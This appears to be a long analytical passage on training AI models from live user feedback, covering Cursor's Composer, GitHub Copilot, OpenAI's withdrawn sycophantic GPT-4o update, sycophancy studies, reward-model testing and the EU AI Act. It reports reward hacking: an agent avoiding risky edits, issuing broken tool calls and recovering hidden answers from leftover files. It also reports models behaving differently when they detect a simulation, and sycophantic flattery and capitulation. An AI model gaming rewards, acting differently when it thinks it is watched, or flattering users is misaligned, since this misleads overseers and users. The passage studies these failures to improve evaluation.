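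Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a team's attempt to do so with the same kind of training loop in an open-source code editor. The team had too few users, so it used a language model to score the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same judge supplied the reward and the test score, so the small model may have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. The attempt shows that the software works, but it did not test learning from users' reactions, which was the purpose of the original experiment.

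### A coding agent updated every five hours

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson and colleagues report three changes from A/B testing of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three results are improvements, but Cursor does not report sample sizes, trial length, margins of error or underlying rates. It is also unclear how much users were reacting to better edits and how much to shorter waits.

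Another weakness of the figure for kept edits is that it can rise when an agent avoids risky edits. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Its editing rate began to fall steeply. Suppose an agent makes 80 routine edits and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90% of the routine edits and 50% of the risky ones. They keep 82 of the 100 edits. If the agent instead answers every risky request with a question, it makes only the 80 routine edits, and users keep 72. The share of edits kept rises from 82% to 90%, but users get ten fewer edits they wanted. Cursor changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but doesn't say whether it ran the A/B test before or after this change.

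Composer's other failure involved broken tool calls, which are commands that the system cannot carry out. Cursor had been discarding these examples from the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarding an example doesn't reinforce it directly, but penalising other failures shifts probability to the remaining outputs, including broken calls, the only failures that went unpenalised. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

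### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. Each hack in a product "essentially becomes a bug report" because people are trying to finish their work, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

Federico Cassano of Cursor offers some support for this in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. A developer who trained and tested only in simulations could therefore miss behavior that live use would reveal.

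But a bug report depends on somebody noticing the problem, objecting to it and getting the objection to the developer. Users may well have been annoyed by the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those records. The clarifying questions would have looked considerate to many users, and Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring the editing rate. It doesn't say that users reported either hack. With Meta's assistant, users' reactions caused the problem, because the hearts they gave taught the model to say goodbye.

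Developers can also catch hacks in simulated training without any users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools.

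Even a properly run live trial can miss faults that are obvious to an attentive user. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) report in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* that two candidate models passed offline tests and met the numerical criteria in an A/B test. Further testing showed that the models made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. In response, the team wrote a short set of test cases for recurring faults.

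Real use produces evidence that a simulation may lack. To find reward hacking in that evidence, a developer has to track a measure that isn't part of the reward, as Cursor did with the editing rate, or examine what the model is doing.

### The same model in a different editor

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, uses feedback less directly than Cursor does. Gong and colleagues trained its suggestion model with rewards from a language-model judge. Over 24 rounds, an agent compared the judge's verdicts with records of which suggestions programmers had accepted or rejected, and rewrote the judge's instructions to make its verdicts match the records more closely. Users' past choices therefore influenced the reward without updating the live model, and the team could test each candidate model before release.

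This did not prevent reward hacking. At one stage the reward included a bonus for responses with several edits. The models learned to earn it by adding trivial comments, so the team removed the bonus.

Two A/B tests of the final model show how much users' reactions depend on the software around it. In one, the team replaced the previous system's two models with the new one. In the other, the team also changed how the editor displayed and stored suggestions.

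| Change per user | New model only | New model and new editor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% (± 7.5) | +4.4% (± 7.4) |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% (± 12.2) | −10.1% (± 9.9) |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | −13.3% (± 7.5) | −3.3% (± 5.7) |

Dismissals rose in one test and fell in the other, although the model's weights were the same in both. One editor setting, which stops an ignored suggestion from reappearing in another form, reduced dismissals by 22% when the team tested it separately. A developer who trained on dismissals while also changing the editor could easily mistake the effect of the editor changes for an effect of the training.

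The margins of error run from about 6 to 12 percentage points, while Cursor reports changes of only 2% to 3% in Composer's kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor's trial may have been much larger, which would make its margins smaller, but readers need those margins to judge whether the changes could be due to chance.

Gong and colleagues are unusually open about a second statistical problem, the number of comparisons they made. They tested 24 candidates and reported 12 measures for each experiment. If a new model made no difference and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. After they corrected for the number of measures, the fall in dismissals was no longer significant, although the new model was still clearly faster. A survey went to about 200 heavy users inside the company. Of the 25 who replied,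 22 had noticed no change in quality and three thought it had improved.

### Hearts, clicks and kept code

These companies measured very different things, and each measure can improve without the product becoming more useful:

| Measure | Product | What else could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | Meta's assistant | A warmer tone or more farewells |
| Engagement depth | Meta's characters | Occasional users leaving |
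| Acceptance rate | Cursor Tab | Making only safe suggestions |
| Share of edits kept | Composer | Avoiding difficult edits |
| Characters kept | Copilot | Making longer suggestions |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | Composer | Unhappy users leaving without a word |

A kept edit is much closer to a real outcome than a heart is. A programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes, and can usually run it to find out whether it works. Sending a heart takes almost no effort, and the sender may never learn that the answer was wrong. Kept edits are also a better signal when measured later. In the first Copilot test, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, but the amount of code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%, a decline that measuring acceptance alone would have missed.

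Code that users keep can also be faulty. The longer of Copilot's two time limits is five minutes, which is enough to catch an accidental acceptance but not a bug that appears in the following week's release.

Another option is to collect feedback from people whose job includes judging the answers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a pilot with customer-support staff in the United States who used a language model while they worked. They judged its output, checked whether the information it had found was relevant, and pointed out what was missing. The developers used these judgments in later updates and cut the time between retraining rounds from months to weeks. Measured helpfulness rose by 8.4%, and staff used the suggestions 4.5% more. Like annotators, the staff gave structured judgments, but they also had a customer waiting and a reason to care whether the answer was right. Few consumer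 products have users who would give such detailed feedback.

### Short trials and selective reports

Most of the trials with a published length lasted about a week, and Copilot's ran for five to 14 days. A week is long enough to see whether people click more, but Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistants improved for a week and then collapsed. People who enjoy a more affectionate chatbot at first may tire of it by the second month or come to depend on it, and neither would appear in these results.

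If a company releases a new checkpoint every five hours, a week-long trial could cover more than 30 versions of the model. Its result would describe the training process over that week, not the version that users have the following week. To find out whether continual training keeps helping, the company could leave a small group of users on an old checkpoint for several months while others get the updates. It could also give a third group a model with the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks. Without that third group, Composer's gains can't be attributed to real users' feedback in particular. They may come from the extra training itself, as much of the gain from training on logged conversations did.

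The companies also decide which results to release, and a company would have little reason to report live training that had made its product worse. Meta's character team did publish its failed version, and Microsoft's team described its rejected candidates, but Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer give figures only for improvements. The announcement of Composer 2.5 includes benchmark results but none from a live trial.

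Rare harms are the hardest to detect in these trials. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful encouragement in one message out of 100,000, and training on hearts doubles that rate. A trial with a million messages in each group would contain about 10 cases in one and 20 in the other, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance. Researchers would first have to find those 30 messages among two million, and user feedback might not help, because the users who received them might have sent a heart.

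## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

A live trial can miss common faults as well as rare ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after an A/B test in which users seemed to like it. Within days, people posted conversations in which ChatGPT heavily praised trivial messages and congratulated someone for stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

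### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI prepares each GPT-4o update by testing many small changes to training separately, then combining them into one model. During reinforcement learning, the reward combines several signals, such as an answer's correctness, its safety and whether users like it. OpenAI meant the April changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

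The updated model flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was wrong and, late that night, changed the system prompt |
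| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. The developer can change it quickly because the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI says its change to the prompt removed much of the harm before it had restored the old version of the model.

### The checks before launch

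OpenAI had tested the update in four ways. It ran fixed sets of questions on maths, coding and chat, and safety tests that focused mostly on risks from malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks". A small share of users tried the update in an A/B test that tracked ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use.

The fixed tests and the A/B test both looked good. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI decided that users' positive reactions outweighed these doubts, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

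In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison considers this the biggest mistake. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, though. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped every release that felt slightly off might release very little.

A better reason to distrust the A/B test is that it partly measured whether the model earned good ratings, which the update had trained it to do. As in the toy model of flattery, ratings can keep rising while the answers get worse for the user.

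User feedback therefore helped to cause the fault and then contributed to OpenAI's decision to launch the update. It also helped to reveal the fault within three days, when far more people were using the model and could describe what was wrong. Posted conversations let other people read and judge the model's answers, which they could not do from a count of thumbs-down ratings.

Complaints reveal a problem only when people notice it and mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9% of the user discussions it analysed, while some people described ChatGPT's validation as good for their mental health. If the April update had been more subtly flattering, it might have stayed in service for months.

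### How much did user ratings contribute?

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and calls the whole explanation an early assessment.

A simple example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one, and the main reward scores the candid answer 0.4 higher. Three changes to training each raise the flattering answer's reward by 0.15. With a KL-penalty strength of 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives:

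| Changes included | Candid answer's lead in reward | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.25 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 27% |
| All three | −0.05 | 62% |

In this example, each change tested alone raises flattery by 6 points, which is easy to miss if nobody is measuring it. Together, the changes raise it by 60 points. It may also be impossible to say what share of the fault came from user ratings, because the same change adds 6 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes last.

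OpenAI could still find out whether the ratings were necessary by training a version with every change except the ratings and comparing it with the withdrawn update. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either of its accounts. Meta's trial of heart reactions is clearer on this point because the versions differed only in the weight of the heart reward.

Several other causes are possible. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Sunday's prompt change worked, which fits that explanation, but a new instruction can also suppress a fault in the model's weights.

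OpenAI had also been trying to make the model feel more intuitive, and the resulting change in personality may have contributed too. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that warmth alone can make a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake.

Sycophancy can also develop before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after each stage of training. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4 points. In SmolLM3, a small model, sycophancy in personal advice rose from 41% to 77% during imitation training and then fell to 74%. In Olmo 3, agreement with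 users' opinions rose by 2 points during preference training and by another 12 during a final stage that used verifiable rewards.

These results weaken the general claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They are much weaker evidence about the April update, because none of the three models was trained on ratings from people using a live product. GPT-4o also became noticeably more sycophantic from one version to the next, so something in that update must have caused the change, whatever the model had learned earlier.

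The incident can be interpreted in two compatible ways, which suggest different remedies. Users' approval may be a flawed target, so that any developer who trains hard on it will get a model that flatters. In that case, the developer should keep ratings out of the reward or strictly limit their influence. Alternatively, approval may be a useful signal that OpenAI weighted too heavily without testing for an obvious side effect. In that case, a direct penalty for sycophancy and a better launch test might be enough.

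### Do people prefer advice that serves them badly?

The first reading depends on how people react to sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 2025 preprint had two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to affirm what the person had done or to disapprove of it. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

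| Outcome | Difference with the affirming chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 |

People gave the affirming chatbot better ratings, even though it left them less willing to make peace. A developer who trained on those ratings would be training the model to affirm users more. Participants often called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realised that it was taking their side.

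The paper's best-known finding, that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is ambiguous. For ordinary advice questions the figure is 48%, and the chart labels describe it as a difference from a human rate of 39%. That suggests percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase would put them at about 58%. A clearer result is that the models sided with the person asking 51% of the time when Reddit users had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

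The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as support. The results therefore show that people prefer support to disapproval, but not that they prefer it to balanced advice. They also can't show whether talking to a sycophantic chatbot is worse than not using a chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that had no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share, after saying which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved choices away from those leanings, narrowing the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann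 think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias.

A chatbot told to be even more sycophantic lost most of this benefit, but it didn't push people further towards their leanings than having no chatbot did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. So more flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings, and the level people like best may be close to what current models already provide.

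The two sets of results probably differ because someone dividing an investment wants to get it right, while someone describing a quarrel may want someone to take their side. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or an ordinary one. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

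Asking people later, or warning them first, may not solve the problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through three weeks of conversations about personal dilemmas. Sycophantic AI consistently made them feel good at the time, but it did not make them humbler about their own views or closer to the people in their lives. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a dispute, and some saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them.

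The evidence therefore supports the first reading strongly for personal conflicts but much more weakly for practical decisions. None of these experiments used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of a live product, which only a small, unusual group of users press.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has documented

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account of the update, it also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

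According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, the company now scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, which directly discouraged flattery. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done in the April trial.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5's main chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 |
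| Live traffic, free users | | 69% lower than GPT-4o |
| Live traffic, paying users | | 75% lower than GPT-4o |

The improvements are large, and the live results make it unlikely that they were limited to the test prompts. But if the same kind of automated grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, part of the fall may come from the model learning what the grader misses. The result supports the second reading in one respect, because it suggests that penalising flattery directly can outweigh whatever else in training encourages it.

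OpenAI continued to learn from users after withdrawing the update. GPT-5 has a router that chooses which model should answer, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models. Because the router doesn't write the answers, it can't learn to flatter users itself, but it could learn to favour a model that does.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, describes work with more than 170 mental-health experts. It reports 65–80% fewer inadequate responses in sensitive conversations and introduces a test of emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18, on which Astra did better than its predecessor. It also describes alignment tests that a model must pass before wider use inside the company. Outsiders can read these results but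 can't easily tell whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches, because the public may never learn of a blocked launch.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Sycophancy remains common in recent models, especially when a user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was sure of something false, such as that traffic lights weigh the cars waiting at them, and argue with each chatbot for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each chatbot ended up asserting the user's false claim or stereotype as true. The figures for false claims include the 2–8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position at the start.

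| Model | False claims, 5 turns | False claims, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these figures measure how long a model resists pressure, not how often people get sycophantic answers. Ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the replies in which the model gave in.

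Rankings like this one depend on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models on short moral dilemmas and compared each reply with the model's reply when the user had not objected. Some objections stated the opposite opinion, while others only questioned the answer. The models' ranking under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was larger under mild doubt (22 points) than under a fairly confident opinion (13 points).

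The average also hides a much larger effect on close dilemmas. When given the confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 26 percentage points more often overall, but 92 points more often on the ten dilemmas where its own answers had been most evenly divided. These cases matter most, since many people ask a chatbot about a personal dilemma because the answer isn't obvious.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise or fall in sycophancy over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell back to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

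Sycophancy in real conversations varies by subject. In a passage Willison quotes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes both as exceptions.

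## Testing, documenting and regulating a model that keeps changing

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether one new model was fit to release. A developer that updates a model every few hours has to make that decision several times a day, and its test reports and legal approvals soon apply to a version that is no longer in use. Preference training before release leaves more time for testing, but the developer still has to choose tests that predict the finished model's behavior.

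### Testing the reward model

The cheapest test of a reward model is held-out accuracy. The developer sets aside some of the annotators' comparisons, trains on the rest, and counts how often the reward model scores the winning answer higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]$$

A reward model cannot get a perfect score on this test because annotators disagree. If three quarters of annotators prefer the same answer in each pair, even a model that always predicts the majority's choice will match only 75% of individual votes. The test also measures only agreement with annotators, who may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

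Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using answers that somebody has checked. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from people chatting with AI models. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones. The reward model has to give the good answer the highest score, so guessing gets 25%. The last column shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters that had the best average in the 2025 paper:

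| Domain | What separates good answers from bad | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models independently agree on whether the answer is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | A majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | Written criteria for when to refuse, then a manual check | 96.7 |
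| Focus | Bad answers respond to a slightly altered question | 98.4 |
| Ties | Every correct answer should outscore every wrong one | 81.2 |

The ties domain tests how a reward model handles questions with several correct answers, which pairs cannot test. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model that strongly prefers "red" would train a chatbot to say "red" every time. The score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

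Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the second version of RewardBench than on the first. Part of the drop comes from having to beat three bad answers instead of one. A reward model that picks the better answer in 90% of pairs would beat all three only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$) if its mistakes were independent. Malik and colleagues also suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version, because scores on the two versions matched less closely for outside models than for models the team had trained itself.

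Some successors are more specialised. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long pieces of writing, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can adapt to one person's preferences.

### Why a high score may not produce a good policy

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts results in use, and it did well for best-of-$N$ selection. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to the same prompts, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

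The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The team trained the same starting model with PPO under 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed close to the DPO version, so beyond a modest benchmark score, a higher one improved the policy little. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These came from a different line of models than the policy, though both lines descended from Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model rather than use that reward model itself.

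*R-Align* (2026) reports on two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in training with either model, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The paper proposes checking the reasons a generative reward model gives as well as its verdicts.

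One cause of the mismatch is that reinforcement learning changes the policy, while best-of-$N$ selection does not. The 2026 statistical study *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title) points out that a reward model that is accurate on the old policy's answers may not be accurate on the new policy's.

Another cause is that accuracy ignores how large the reward gaps are. Two reward models that always rank answers correctly both have 100% accuracy, even if one scores the better answer 1 point higher and the other only 0.01 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy multiplies the better answer's odds by about 22,000 with the first reward model and by 1.1 with the second. The developer could lower $\beta$ for the second, but no single value would suit a reward model whose gaps are large on some prompts and tiny on others.

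Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors don't harm training and others help it. Misranking two answers that the policy almost never gives has little effect. If the policy usually gives a mediocre answer, a reward model that scores this answer too low can push the policy towards a good one faster. The paper proposes measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predict the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but sometimes they still predict it poorly.

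Estimates of how well benchmarks predict training results vary. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 between benchmark scores and results after RLHF. For *Personalized RewardBench*, the rank correlation with PPO results was only 0.37, though for two alternatives it was at most 0.14. These studies used different reward models and training set-ups, and Malik and colleagues' results suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. A benchmark can help developers reject a bad reward model, but they still need to test the policy.

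The usual test of a model is its win rate, the share of prompts on which people or an AI judge prefer its answer to another model's. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. A good overall win rate can also hide a serious fault. If a new model wins 60% of comparisons on ordinary requests but only 10% on medical ones, and medical requests make up a tenth of the test, it still wins 55% overall. Developers therefore need separate results for the subjects where mistakes do the most harm, with enough prompts in each.

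### Testing each checkpoint

A developer that trains a model in service needs automated tests. A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that each new checkpoint must pass before release, to catch abilities that training has damaged. Cursor acknowledges that an update to Composer can be worse than the previous version. According to Daily Dose of DS's *RL Course Part 13*, the company runs each candidate through several suites, including its own CursorBench.

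Small declines can add up quickly when releases are frequent. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week. If each one lowers the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, the model loses almost 7 points in a week. A suite of 1,000 tasks on which the model succeeds 70% of the time has a standard error of about 1.4 points, too large to reliably detect a single 0.2-point drop. The developer should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with its predecessor.

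A test suite also covers only the faults someone thought to include, which is why OpenAI's checks in April 2025 could miss sycophancy. Models now often infer that they may be in a test, which makes it more valuable to observe them in use after release.

A developer can also try to predict users' reactions before release. Han and colleagues ran ten versions of Meta's assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the scores from their classifier, which predicts heart reactions. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would help a team decide which model to test live.

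None of the ten models was trained directly on the classifier's score. A model trained on it may earn a high score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes, so the correlation might not hold for that model. The score also predicts only hearts, so Han and colleagues recommend using it alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

### Releasing to some users first

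A staged rollout gives a new checkpoint to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can affect, but a short stage gives little evidence about rare harms. If reviewers find no serious case among 100,000 messages, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000. On a service with 100 million messages a day, that rate would produce 3,000 cases a day.

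Stages that last days do not fit a five-hour cycle, because several newer versions would be ready before the first stage ended. One solution is to give every checkpoint to a small group of consenting users, who supply fresh feedback, and give everyone else one thoroughly tested checkpoint every week or month. The developer collects less feedback this way, but a fault that lasts only a day never reaches most users.

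To measure slow effects, a developer can keep a holdback group, a random sample of users who stay on an old version for months. Suppose 60% of users normally stay for three months. Detecting a fall to 59%, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 38,000 people in each group, and large services have enough users for this.

The comparison must include everyone originally assigned to each group, even those who leave. Otherwise, departures can make a worse version look better, as they did in the earlier example of the flattering chatbot. The holdback group also needs urgent safety fixes, which the developer can often supply through filters or instructions without changing the old weights.

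Retention is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether people stay because a product helps them or because they have come to depend on it. Later outcomes are more informative. For example, the developer of a chatbot that gives advice could ask a random sample of users what they did with the advice and how it turned out.

Quick reactions are a weak substitute for these measures. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Hearts are rare, however, so if the share refers to hearts per message, the 28% rise in Meta's trial would raise those odds by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to stay. Han and colleagues also warn that predicting retention from a model's answers is much harder than predicting hearts.

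### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means restoring an earlier checkpoint. The developer has to keep that checkpoint working with the current software. They also have to decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, so that staff don't have to argue about it during an incident.

Choosing which checkpoint to restore can be difficult. With a new version every five hours, a fault found after three days could have started in any of about 14 versions. If the fault persisted once it appeared, the developer can test the middle version, keep the half that contains the start, and repeat. Four tests are enough to find the first bad checkpoint. A fault that grew slowly has no clear starting point, and restoring a version with no trace of it may mean losing weeks of improvements.

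The developer should record which version produced each answer, so that reactions to the faulty version can be kept out of the next round of training. If the product has a memory, notes that the faulty version saved about users will remain after the rollback unless the developer removes them.

The timing problem is harder for outside testers. A team that needs three weeks to examine a model would report on a checkpoint about 100 releases old. It could instead examine the update process by testing randomly chosen checkpoints and reviewing the rules that block a release. It could also plant a known fault in a candidate to see whether the developer's checks catch it. Regulators have similarly allowed developers of systems that keep learning to describe future changes in advance.

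### The EU AI Act

The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. A general chatbot or coding assistant in ordinary use would not normally be classed as high-risk, so these rules don't cover most of the products in the live trials.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, a recruitment tool might learn from which applicants employers interview. If it ranks older applicants low, employers rarely see or interview them, and the tool learns to rank them lower still. The developer could weaken this loop by showing employers some applicants at random and training the tool on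 the employers' decisions about them. The article lets the developer choose the measures and sets no numerical limit.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and another after any substantial modification. But changes that the developer set in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The recruitment tool's developer might specify weekly retraining, a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap in selection rates between age groups. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment. Using the tool to choose whom to dismiss would need one, because under the Act's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, a system with a new purpose counts as a new system.

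This exemption is only as strict as the first assessment, which developers carry out without an outside body for most of the listed uses, including recruitment. A developer could therefore set generous limits and then approve them.

A customer whose modification results in a high-risk system may also take on the legal duties of that system's provider, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. This could happen to a firm that buys a general model and trains it on its own staff's feedback to screen job applicants.

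Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data throughout a high-risk system's lifetime to check that it still meets the requirements. This data could include ratings and complaints, but these would not be enough for the recruitment tool, because an applicant it ranked last may never learn that it was used.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed some of these rules. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

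| Provision | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Limits on feedback loops | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 43 | A new assessment after substantial changes, except those fixed in advance | The delay does not name it |
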